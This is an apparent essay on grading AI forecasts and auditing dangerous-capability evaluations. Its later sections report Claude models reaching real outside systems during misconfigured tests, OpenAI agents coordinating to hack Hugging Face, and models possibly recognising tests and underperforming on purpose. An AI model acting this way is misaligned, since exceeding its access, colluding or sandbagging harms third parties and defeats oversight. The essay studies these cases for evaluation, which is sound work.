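On August 16 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's. Some of the increase may come from changes to the list of predictions rather than from faster progress, because the team had dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and its computing predictions for late 2025. The computing predictions had mostly been on pace, but the benchmark predictions included one of the team's worst overestimates, so dropping them raised the average. Readers would need scores for the same predictions on both dates to know how much AI progress had sped up.

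Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, made ten forecasts in January 2026 about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks an 80% chance and five harder ones a 20% chance. She scored the forecasts in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models. AI had clearly done two of the tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's mathematics olympiad. It had arguably done two more, but it was still far from able to organise a wedding, which was another of the tasks.

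Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of milestones reached is weak evidence for this on its own. Her probabilities implied five by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate, and AI had reached two to four by then. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

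#### Three verdicts on FrontierMath

The strongest evidence that forecasts were too low comes from LEAP, FRI's monthly survey of superforecasters, the general public and 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds. Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls funded the panel. FRI pays the experts about $167 per survey and offers prizes for accuracy.

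Todd, himself a member of the panel, compared many of its forecasts with events in October 2026. FrontierMath, whose problems might take a doctoral student several days, shows how one benchmark can produce different verdicts:

| Forecasters | When they forecast | Forecast | Best score | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Around the start of 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% at the end of 2025 | About right |
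| Todd | August 2025 | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |
| Median LEAP expert | Mid-2025 | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Median member of the public | Mid-2025 | 50% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Far too low |

Todd expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest respondents had expected for the end of 2025. The starting figures may explain part of the difference. AI Digest used the 24% that OpenAI had measured for its model o3, while LEAP gave a best score of 19%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced o3 and about 10% too high afterwards.

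Forecasts about programming were even further off. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult problems from programming contests. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of its hard problems by 2030. According to Todd, AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

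Even a year-end forecast made in spring 2026 was almost met within weeks. In a survey that began on April 20, LEAP's experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, when the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

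The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, with a computer-checked proof. LEAP's median expert had given such a success a 60% chance by 2040, which isn't clearly wrong, but Todd had given it 7% by the end of 2027. He recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Singling out Schmidt afterwards as a good forecaster would illustrate the forecaster's dilemma.

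Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale, where a jump from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

Some of the forecasts he used aren't due until 2030, which biases his comparison towards finding underestimates, as in the earlier example of 100 milestones. The forecast of 75% on FrontierMath is already known to be too low, because the score has reached 94%. LEAP's median expert also expected that by 2030 self-driving cars would make 20% of American ride-hailing trips and AI would use 7% of the country's electricity. If those forecasts are too high, nobody can show it until 2030.

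Forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low on the whole, especially in mathematics and programming, and many were far too low. Forecasts for 2025 were mixed. Superforecasters' 2022 forecasts were too low, those of AI Digest's enthusiasts were close, and those in AI 2027 were too high. A single acceleration in AI progress could have caused most of the underestimates for 2026.

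### Revenue, adoption and jobs

Revenue forecasts were also too low. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

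An outdated starting figure explains about 40% of the gap between the median revenue forecast of $16 billion and the outcome of $30.4 billion. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies had a combined revenue of $4.7 billion, but this used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year the real total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct start. Forecasters still underestimated growth, which was by a factor of almost five.

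A better starting figure could change whether forecasts of AI use at work look too low or too high. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected people to use AI in 4% of their work by the end of 2025. The result was 5.7%, so the forecast looks too low. But Murphy and colleagues had shown the panel an estimate of 2% for November 2024, so the forecasters expected AI use to double. A later version of the same research put the November 2024 figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If 4.1% is right and comparable with the 5.7%, AI use grew by only about 39%, and the forecasters expected too much growth. It is therefore not yet clear whether adoption forecasts tend to be too low or too high.

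The AI Futures Project had a similar problem with its estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. The team has lowered its estimate for early 2025 so much that its estimate for the end of that year was close to the value it had originally assumed for the start. The scenario's forecast of the speed-up therefore looks too high partly because its starting value was too high.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026, and he finds none so far. LEAP's median expert predicted that the number of white-collar jobs in America would grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. That forecast can't be scored until the end of 2030. Even then, the result won't show how many jobs AI destroyed, because the question asked only about the total number of jobs.

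The best case that people oversold AI's economic effects comes from famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 of "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026 five had settled, and only one had come true, the gold medal at the mathematics olympiad. The four failures were all too high:

- Radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks).
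- AI would write 90% of code by 2025 (Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic).
- AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk).
- AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI).

Anyone who had planned a career or a training programme around the prediction about radiologists would have made a serious mistake. But the list of predictions is very short, and widely publicised predictions tend to be extreme. A moderate one, such as that AI will write 30% of code, attracts little attention. Todd also thinks that AI company leaders were too optimistic, but only slightly, because what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. By that standard, the prediction about radiologists is still a clear failure, but a prediction about coding that came true a year late would be a near miss.

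Whether the prediction about agents counts as correct also depends on its wording. The Ledger counts it as a miss, but the AI Futures Project judged a similar prediction in its own scenario "fairly accurate". The scenario had said that specialised coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions in mid-2025, and by September of that year Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year.

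So far, then, dramatic predictions about jobs with early deadlines have been too high, and modest ones have been about right.

### Dangers, propaganda and politics

Forecasts about harm are the hardest to grade because people mean different things by "harm". AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would increase and a 65% chance that the autonomy rating would, and both did. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could grade that question.

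Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much AI could help a beginner make such a weapon. A single 30% forecast for an event that happened is weak evidence of this. The event was also a company's decision about how to rate its own model's capabilities, which is not evidence that people have suffered harm.

Forecasts of social and political harm have done worse. The most recent scorecard, *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up. For example, Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents and 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. But he also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet divided into separate ideological networks, and AI persuasion that changed people's political views. He now says the propaganda happened, but less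 than he feared, and that he was probably wrong about persuasion.

AI 2027 shows a similar pattern. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but Chinese AI companies still compete independently. The AI Futures Project says its biggest error was its forecast of public attention to AI, although it suspects that it chose a poor measure. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated public concern. In both cases, a poll could rise only slightly even if people discussed AI much more, because the AI Digest question counts only people who consider technology the country's most important problem.

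FutureSearch is more impressed by the scenario's political predictions. AI 2027 predicted conflict between the government and AI staff who cared about safety. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the military's demands, though a judge later blocked the decision. The parallel is striking, but the scenario was about individual employees losing influence inside a company. FutureSearch also admits that it can't measure how many details of a story came true.

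Nardo's explanation is that forecasters can extend a trend for computing power or benchmark scores but have no such trend for politics. This is plausible, but two scenarios that share authors are too little evidence to establish it. Also, most of Nardo's examples are social harms that proved smaller than Kokotajlo expected, so the pattern might reflect one person's fears rather than how hard politics is to forecast.

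No scorecard can yet test forecasts of an AI catastrophe. As an indirect test, FRI compared people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Having correctly predicted fast progress on benchmarks, or that hydrogen would stay expensive, is therefore no reason to trust someone more on the risk of extinction.

Overall, forecasts of dangerous abilities seem to have been too low, on thin evidence, and those of propaganda and political upheaval too high.

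### The scorecards compared

Some graders record only whether each forecast was a hit, a partial hit or a miss, which makes it hard to tell whether the forecasts predicted too much or too little progress. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its latest ten, from 2025, were two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so its success rate for that year is 20% or 70%, depending on whether partial hits count.

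The forecasters attribute their misses more to timing than to direction. They predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which was too early. But they also expected investment in humanoid robots to fade, which was too pessimistic. They scored highest on what companies would do (75%, with half credit for partial hits) and lowest on investment and geopolitics (38% each, with only four predictions per topic).

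Several people have graded *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, which called human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". After one year, Nathan Delisle found that computing power and algorithms had improved at roughly the pace Aschenbrenner projected. After two years, another grader judged three of eight main predictions to be on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade, but the best of them were three to six months behind the leading models. A supporter could reply that Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, which they have.

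The verdict on Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction may have changed within months. He had sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion, and in March 2026 Jamie Harris's most generous estimate put it at about $60 billion. By July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, which would fulfil the prediction if companies' combined revenue counts.

| Scorecard | Forecasts | Grader and stake | Measure | Date | Result |
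|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prieto | 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament | Worked for the tournament's sponsor | Where outcomes fell in the forecast range | July 2023 | Benchmarks too low, most other measures too high |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 38 resolved questions, 169 people | Organised the tournament | Probability given to the outcome, accuracy scores | September 2025 | AI too low, climate technology too high |
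| Epoch AI | 11 questions, 421 people | Worked with the survey's organisers | Median forecast against outcome | Early 2026 | Benchmarks mostly close, revenue too low, public concern too high |
| AI Futures Project | 15 numerical predictions in AI 2027 | Wrote the scenario | Pace ratio | February 2026 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| AI Futures Project | A revised list from AI 2027 | Wrote the scenario | Pace ratio | August 2026 | 70–90% of the predicted pace |
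| *Situational Awareness* after two years | 8 main predictions | Runs a website of such grades | On track, wrong, open or too early | Mid-2026 | 3 on track, 1 wrong, 4 undecided |
| Planned Obsolescence | 10 predictions for 2026 | Cotra made the predictions | Done or not done | August 2026 | Progress 30–50% faster than predicted |
| AI Forecast Ledger | 11 loud claims, 5 settled | Presents itself as a check on loud claims | Hit or miss | September 2026 | 4 of 5 too high |
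| State of AI Report | 69 predictions since 2018 | Made the predictions | Hit, partial hit or miss | Yearly to 2026 | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |
| Todd | His own forecasts, LEAP's and others | Argued in 2025 for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030 | Forecast against outcome | October 2026 | Almost everyone too low |
| Nardo | Two scenarios | Counts the forecasters' record as "ours" | Claim by claim | December 2026 | Technology mostly right, politics mostly wrong |

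The table omits Grady's archive because it has no label for successes, and Muehlhauser's exercise with Claude because he set no criteria for a correct prediction.

An admission of error can go against the grader's interest or serve it. The AI Futures Project had something to lose by reporting that its scenario ran ahead of events, as did FRI by reporting that superforecasters, on whom much of its research depends, had underestimated AI the most. Todd also admits mistakes, but his finding that he was too cautious strengthens his warning that human-level AI might come soon. His benchmark figures leave little room for biased grading, but his choice of forecasts is weaker because he used only a handful of LEAP's questions.

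None of these graders drew a random sample from a full list of forecasts. The two tournaments come closest, because the organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers and the graders included every question that had clearly resolved. In both, forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks and overestimated something else, but neither tournament covers the progress made in 2026.

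## How to audit dangerous-capability evaluations

None of these scorecards graded dangerous-capability evaluations. Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, describes capability evaluations as "closer to snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development". They are therefore harder to grade than forecasts. If a model fails a hacking test in May and criminals use its successor to hack a bank in December, the May result could still have been correct.

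*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use evaluations to look ahead. Evaluators test for a precursor, a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one, and the developer treats further training as safe while the precursor is missing. This fails if the dangerous ability appears at the same time as the precursor, or so soon after it that no test falls in between. An auditor can check for this afterwards by establishing when each ability first appeared. If a company tests every six months and the dangerous ability came one month after its precursor, the warning time was too short even if every test result was right.

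The auditor therefore has to separate a finding about the model, a prediction of what people will do with it, and a decision about how to respond. Companies rarely separate them. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone can "cleanly verify" or refute. As with a vague forecast, someone who doesn't know the outcome should write down what the company was claiming before anyone grades the claim.

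### From a test score to harm

Four steps separate a high score from a real attack, and an evaluator can be right about one step but wrong about the next.

| Step | Why the evaluators may expect too little | Why they may expect too much | What an auditor can check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| From test score to real ability | They didn't get the best out of the model, or it underperformed on purpose | The model had seen the answers, or the test was easier than real work | Retests of the same model with better tools and new questions |
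| From ability to uplift for a person | Users get better at working with the model over months | People could have found the same help online, or can't carry out the advice | Randomised trials that include a group without AI |
| From uplift to attempted misuse | More people want to do harm than expected | Few people want to, or they prefer simpler methods | Blocked requests, criminal cases, misuse of downloadable models |
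| From attempt to harm | Defences are weaker than expected | Attackers lack equipment, or somebody stops them | Investigations of attacks and near misses |

Suppose evaluators are 80% sure that a model has a dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it gives novices substantial help. If it gives that help, there is a 10% chance that somebody who received it attempts an attack within a year, and a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of a successful attack that year is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

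If the year passes without an attack, the probability that the model has the ability falls only from 80% to 79.8%. A sponsor who cites the lack of an attack as proof that the evaluators exaggerated is relying on almost no evidence. An attack would be much stronger evidence that the model has the ability, but only if investigators could establish that the attackers used this model and needed its help.

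Researchers seem to disagree about which test results to trust. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. They consider a low score a good sign and a high score ambiguous. Barnett and Thiergart argue almost the reverse, that a success proves the model has an ability but a failure proves little, because someone may later get the model to perform better.

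Both can be right because Barnett and Thiergart are discussing the step from a score to an ability, while Ho and Berg are discussing all the steps from a test question to a weapon. In the ProtocolQA test, for example, models have to find errors that were inserted into published laboratory protocols. A model that finds the errors clearly has that skill, but the skill may add little to what an attacker can do, because the attacker could download the correct protocol. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

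### When a false alarm is the right decision

A developer can act on a risk without claiming that it is likely. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a harm that costs $20 million. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1/20, or 5%.

Imagine a perfectly calibrated evaluator who looks at 100 models that each have a 5% chance of causing the harm. The developer takes precautions with all of them. About five of the models would have caused harm and 95 wouldn't have, so there are 19 false alarms for each true one. More generally:

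| Probability of harm without the precaution | False alarms for each true one | Cost of 100 precautions | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 100 | 40 |
| 5% | 19 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 200 |
| 25% | 3 | 100 | 500 |

Even when nine out of ten alarms are false, the precautions prevent twice as much harm as they cost if they always work. If they work only half the time, the threshold for acting rises from a 5% chance that the alarm is true to a 10% chance.

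A run of false alarms is also weak evidence that the evaluator exaggerated, just as ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence for one forecast of a rare catastrophe over another. Twenty independent false alarms in a row are only about 2.3 times as likely if the true probability of harm is 1% as if it is 5%.

The sponsor's belief can affect its estimate of the harm's severity as well as its probability. Somebody who rates the severity at 5 instead of 20 needs a probability above 20% before acting, and will consider most of the precautions in the table foolish. The auditor should report whether the probabilities were accurate and, separately, how bad the harm would have to be to justify acting on them. Readers can then use their own estimate of the harm.

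#### The safeguards on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", as quoted by Ho and Berg, and said it could no longer clearly rule out such a risk.

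Anthropic didn't claim that Opus 4 *was* that dangerous. An auditor can't count its assessment as a failed prediction just because nobody ever uses the model to make a weapon, or as a successful warning just because later models turn out to be dangerous.

The auditor can still ask whether the evidence in May 2025 left the question open. Ho and Berg concluded a few weeks later that it did. They found no strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the tests covered too little to dismiss the possibility. For instance, none of the companies' tests addressed the physical skill that people acquire only through laboratory work, and few if any addressed the difficulty of getting a laboratory.

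A company can truthfully say "we can't rule it out" about almost any model if its tests are weak enough, so the auditor should find out what result would have changed the company's decision. Anthropic has some defence because its earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, stayed below even the company's most conservative biological thresholds, which shows that its procedure could produce either answer.

One of the tests may have been less informative. Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a bioweapon, and said it would consider the additional risk significant if people with the model scored five times as high as people with only the internet. The internet group scored 25%. If the scale ended at 100%, the largest possible improvement was fourfold, and no model could have reached the threshold. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether the scale ended at 100%, because Anthropic hadn't published its range.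 A test with a threshold that no model can reach gives the same result whether or not the model is dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

### When the expected harm doesn't happen

If precautions work, even true alarms lead to no harm. In the example of 100 models, the five dangerous ones would look like the 95 harmless ones.

The American officials who checked old intelligence estimates in the 1950s and early 1960s had this problem. A 1955 estimate had suggested that Brazil would move further to the left, but the country took a moderate course. The reviewers attributed this partly to the Brazilian army and partly to a US decision to give Brazil substantial economic aid. When they reviewed a decade of estimates on India, they noted that a good prediction might fail because American policy had changed sharply after the estimate, or even in response to it.

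This may be true, but it is also a convenient excuse for anybody whose predicted disaster didn't arrive. An auditor should accept it only with evidence that somebody with authority read the warning, acted on it in time, and did enough to change the outcome. Many warnings are conditional, such as "without safeguards, people will misuse this model". If the developer added safeguards, the condition was never met, and the auditor should record that instead of calling the warning right or wrong.

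#### Y2K and GPT-2

The Y2K problem arose because many computer programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. Predictions ranged from billing errors to planes falling out of the sky. When January 1, 2000, passed with mostly minor failures, many people decided that the warnings had been nonsense.

Programmers had been making Y2K repairs for years, some for more than a decade, and had found real faults by testing programs with the clock set forward. That is good evidence that the repairs prevented failures, but much weaker evidence that they prevented a catastrophe or that all the spending was necessary. Countries such as Italy and Russia prepared later and spent far less than the United States, and they also had few serious failures. This may be partly because they depended less on computers and could use software that companies elsewhere had already fixed.

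An auditor could reasonably conclude that the warnings about faults were right but the predictions of general collapse were too pessimistic, especially those from late 1999, when governments were already confident that the repairs had worked. A single verdict on "the Y2K warnings" would hide this difference.

The release of GPT-2, an early language model, is easier to judge because the precaution ended, so an auditor can look at what happened without it. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released progressively larger versions and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. No widespread harm from GPT-2 became known, so the delay probably prevented little, although machine-written text is hard to detect. The delay may still have been reasonable, since it lasted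 only nine months and OpenAI couldn't know at the start how much harm the model would do.

#### Telling prevention from a false alarm

Auditors can make a similar comparison using downloadable models while the precaution is still in place. A developer can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers, and users can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. If such a model is as capable as a guarded one and nobody misuses it, the safeguards on the guarded model probably weren't preventing much.

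By late 2026 people could download models that were generally more capable than Opus 4. Whether people misuse these models over the next few years will be some evidence of what the safeguards on Opus 4 achieved, but it won't be conclusive. A developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data, so two models with the same general ability may differ in their ability to help with dangerous biology.

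Near misses can show that someone attempted harm even though none followed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Dario Amodei's reply to a critic of Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", and that it had seen and blocked potential attempts to use its models for bioweapons. If so, some people did try, but a blocked request doesn't show that the person could have built anything. Anthropic also decides what counts as a potential attempt. An outside auditor could check Anthropic's classifications by classifying a random sample of blocked and ordinary requests without seeing the company's labels.

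The number of near misses found also depends on how thoroughly somebody searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed and that Anthropic came across in August while collecting material for METR.

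Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four cases already known and classed no others as serious. That is fairly reassuring, because a search that caught only half of such cases would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incident. Claude was also looking for misconduct by Claude, so an auditor should have people or a different company's model check a sample.

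Safeguards sometimes fail without anyone noticing, which lets an auditor compare the period of failure with times when they worked. According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and retroactively worsened one of its chemical and biological risk ratings. If the company still has the records, an auditor could look for dangerous requests that got through during the gap and find out what the people who sent them did next. Finding no harm would be weak evidence that the classifiers were unnecessary, since would-be attackers didn't know about the gap and may not have tried.

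### Testing old models again

The step from score to ability is the easiest to check, as long as the old model still exists. In CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Researchers at Google then gave the same model better scaffolding, the tools and procedures that surround a model while it works. Barnett and Thiergart report that the model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

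The model hadn't changed, so the original evaluators had greatly underestimated it. This example is old, and newer models may depend less on scaffolding because developers train them to use tools, but it shows how large the error can be.

A retest with better tools can reveal only underestimates. If the score rises, the original was too low, but if it stays the same, the original might still have been too high. A sponsor who believes that evaluators missed dangers could order only retests of this kind and would never see evidence of overestimates. The auditor should therefore also write new questions of the same difficulty. If a model scored 80% on published questions but scores 55% on new ones, the original score was probably inflated, perhaps because the answers were in the model's training data.

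To find out who made the mistake, an auditor can run the old model in three ways:

- with the original set-up, to confirm that the score can be reproduced
- with the best tools that were publicly available when the evaluators did their work
- with the best tools available today

If the score rises sharply with the tools of the time, the evaluators didn't try hard enough. If it rises only with today's tools, they did a reasonable job, but whoever used their result to predict what people could do with the released model underestimated it. The distinction matters especially for downloadable models, because nobody can withdraw them when better tools appear.

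The retest should also match the abilities of the attacker the original evaluation considered. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a government's hackers. If an evaluation concluded that a model wouldn't help a lone amateur, the fact that a team of specialists later got more out of the model doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

Retests can miss an ability if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Extra training on the task may bring out the hidden ability, but this requires examples of success, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and nobody can supply those for an attack that no human has thought of.

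### Trials with novices

Even a very capable model is harmful only to the extent that it helps people do things they couldn't otherwise do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing three groups: people with ordinary resources such as a search engine, people who also have the AI model, and the model working alone. They define uplift as a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

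An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody in the group without AI succeeds and somebody in the group with AI does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. With small groups, an infinite ratio may be due to chance. If 5% of unaided novices can do a task, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of including nobody who can.

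Vaccaro and colleagues found that earlier studies by AI companies had too few participants or lacked a proper comparison group. Trials need to be large when few people succeed at the task. If AI raises the success rate fivefold, from 2% to 10%, a trial needs about 220 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

They also argue that these studies should guard more against missing a danger than against raising a false alarm, for example by correcting less strictly for the number of comparisons. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, but an auditor who wants to know the direction of past errors needs to treat both kinds of mistake equally. Their other advice suits both purposes. A trial that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that a model is safe, and anyone who claims the model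 is safe must show that the uplift was below a limit chosen in advance.

A laboratory trial from summer 2025 comes closest to this design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices randomly assigned to work with AI models or with only the internet. Their tasks together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference of about one person.

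The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely across the tasks, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have had no effect or more than doubled the chance of success, but a fivefold increase on a typical task is unlikely.

AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, which suggests that some of the uplift came from novices passing on the models' answers. An evaluator who tested only written work would probably have overestimated how much 2025 models could help in a laboratory.

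Laboratory trials can also overestimate or underestimate uplift. Before these results appeared, Ho and Berg warned that a trial may overestimate uplift if the task is too simple or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may underestimate uplift because real attackers have more time and stronger motives.

The laboratory trial is modest evidence that models of Opus 4's generation gave beginners limited practical help. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to act on Opus 4 in May 2025, because nobody had the result then. It also can't establish what later models can do. Amodei's "concerning results" may come from newer models or different tasks, so an auditor would need the details of those trials to decide whether they conflict with this one.

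### Cyber evaluations and real attacks

Auditors can follow the whole chain more easily for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because cyberattacks are far more common and often leave records. Events in 2026 confirmed that models could break into real systems, but the known cases involving developers' own agents didn't follow the path evaluators usually have in mind.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and working together before they hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026. No criminal had asked for their help, so there was no uplift for a person and no attempted misuse. An evaluation based on outside attackers could have measured the agents' hacking ability correctly and still missed how the harm would happen. The auditor should therefore grade an evaluation's prediction of how harm would happen separately from its measurement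 of ability.

In the four Claude incidents, the models also reached real systems during testing. They were running without the safeguards that customers get, as is normal in such tests. The incidents are therefore evidence of what the models could do, but not of how well the safeguards work after release.

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that internal evaluations had found significant progress in programming and cybersecurity, and that the model had crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. The Hugging Face attack happened before this evaluation, so an auditor can't count it as a success for the evaluation. If Astra never causes serious damage, an auditor will again have to work out whether the pause prevented it.

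Auditors can check evaluations against real cyberattacks by drawing a random sample of investigated attacks and finding out, for each one, which model the attackers used, what it let them do that they couldn't have done otherwise, and whether an evaluation had found that ability. This is a better test than comparing evaluation scores with the total number of attacks, which can rise because more victims report them or because attackers use a downloadable model that the evaluators never tested.

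Suppose investigators can answer these questions for 80 attacks. In 60, AI only made familiar techniques faster. In 15, it provided an ability that evaluators had found, and in the other five it provided one that they had underestimated by judging it to be absent. A sample of attacks can't reveal overestimates, because an ability that exists only in an evaluator's report never appears in an attack. The auditor therefore also needs to list every ability that evaluators reported and check how many have appeared in practice after a fixed time. Some real abilities won't have appeared, because attackers have no reason to use a sophisticated method when a stolen password is enough.

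### A worked audit: METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about the risks from its own models. These reviews mostly assess current models, so they aren't fully retrospective, but they show how an auditor can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it.

The claim that METR examined in October 2026 comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to July 15. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It based this rating on eight claims. Several are that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities or severe undiscovered misalignment, and others are that monitoring and other defences would probably limit the damage if they did. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, for example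 if models recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

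They also weren't confident that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk, and whether they would have is the test from the opening section. Suppose the methods give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is higher. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so a reader who was 80% sure that the risk was low should become about 86% sure.

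The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could test whether the argument was coherent, but not whether Anthropic had left out or misread important evidence. It also couldn't establish that the models were well aligned, since a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested would produce much the same record.

METR's other reviews reached similar conclusions:

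| Review | Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict | METR's reservations or reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed that the risk was low | Partly because the models had limited abilities |
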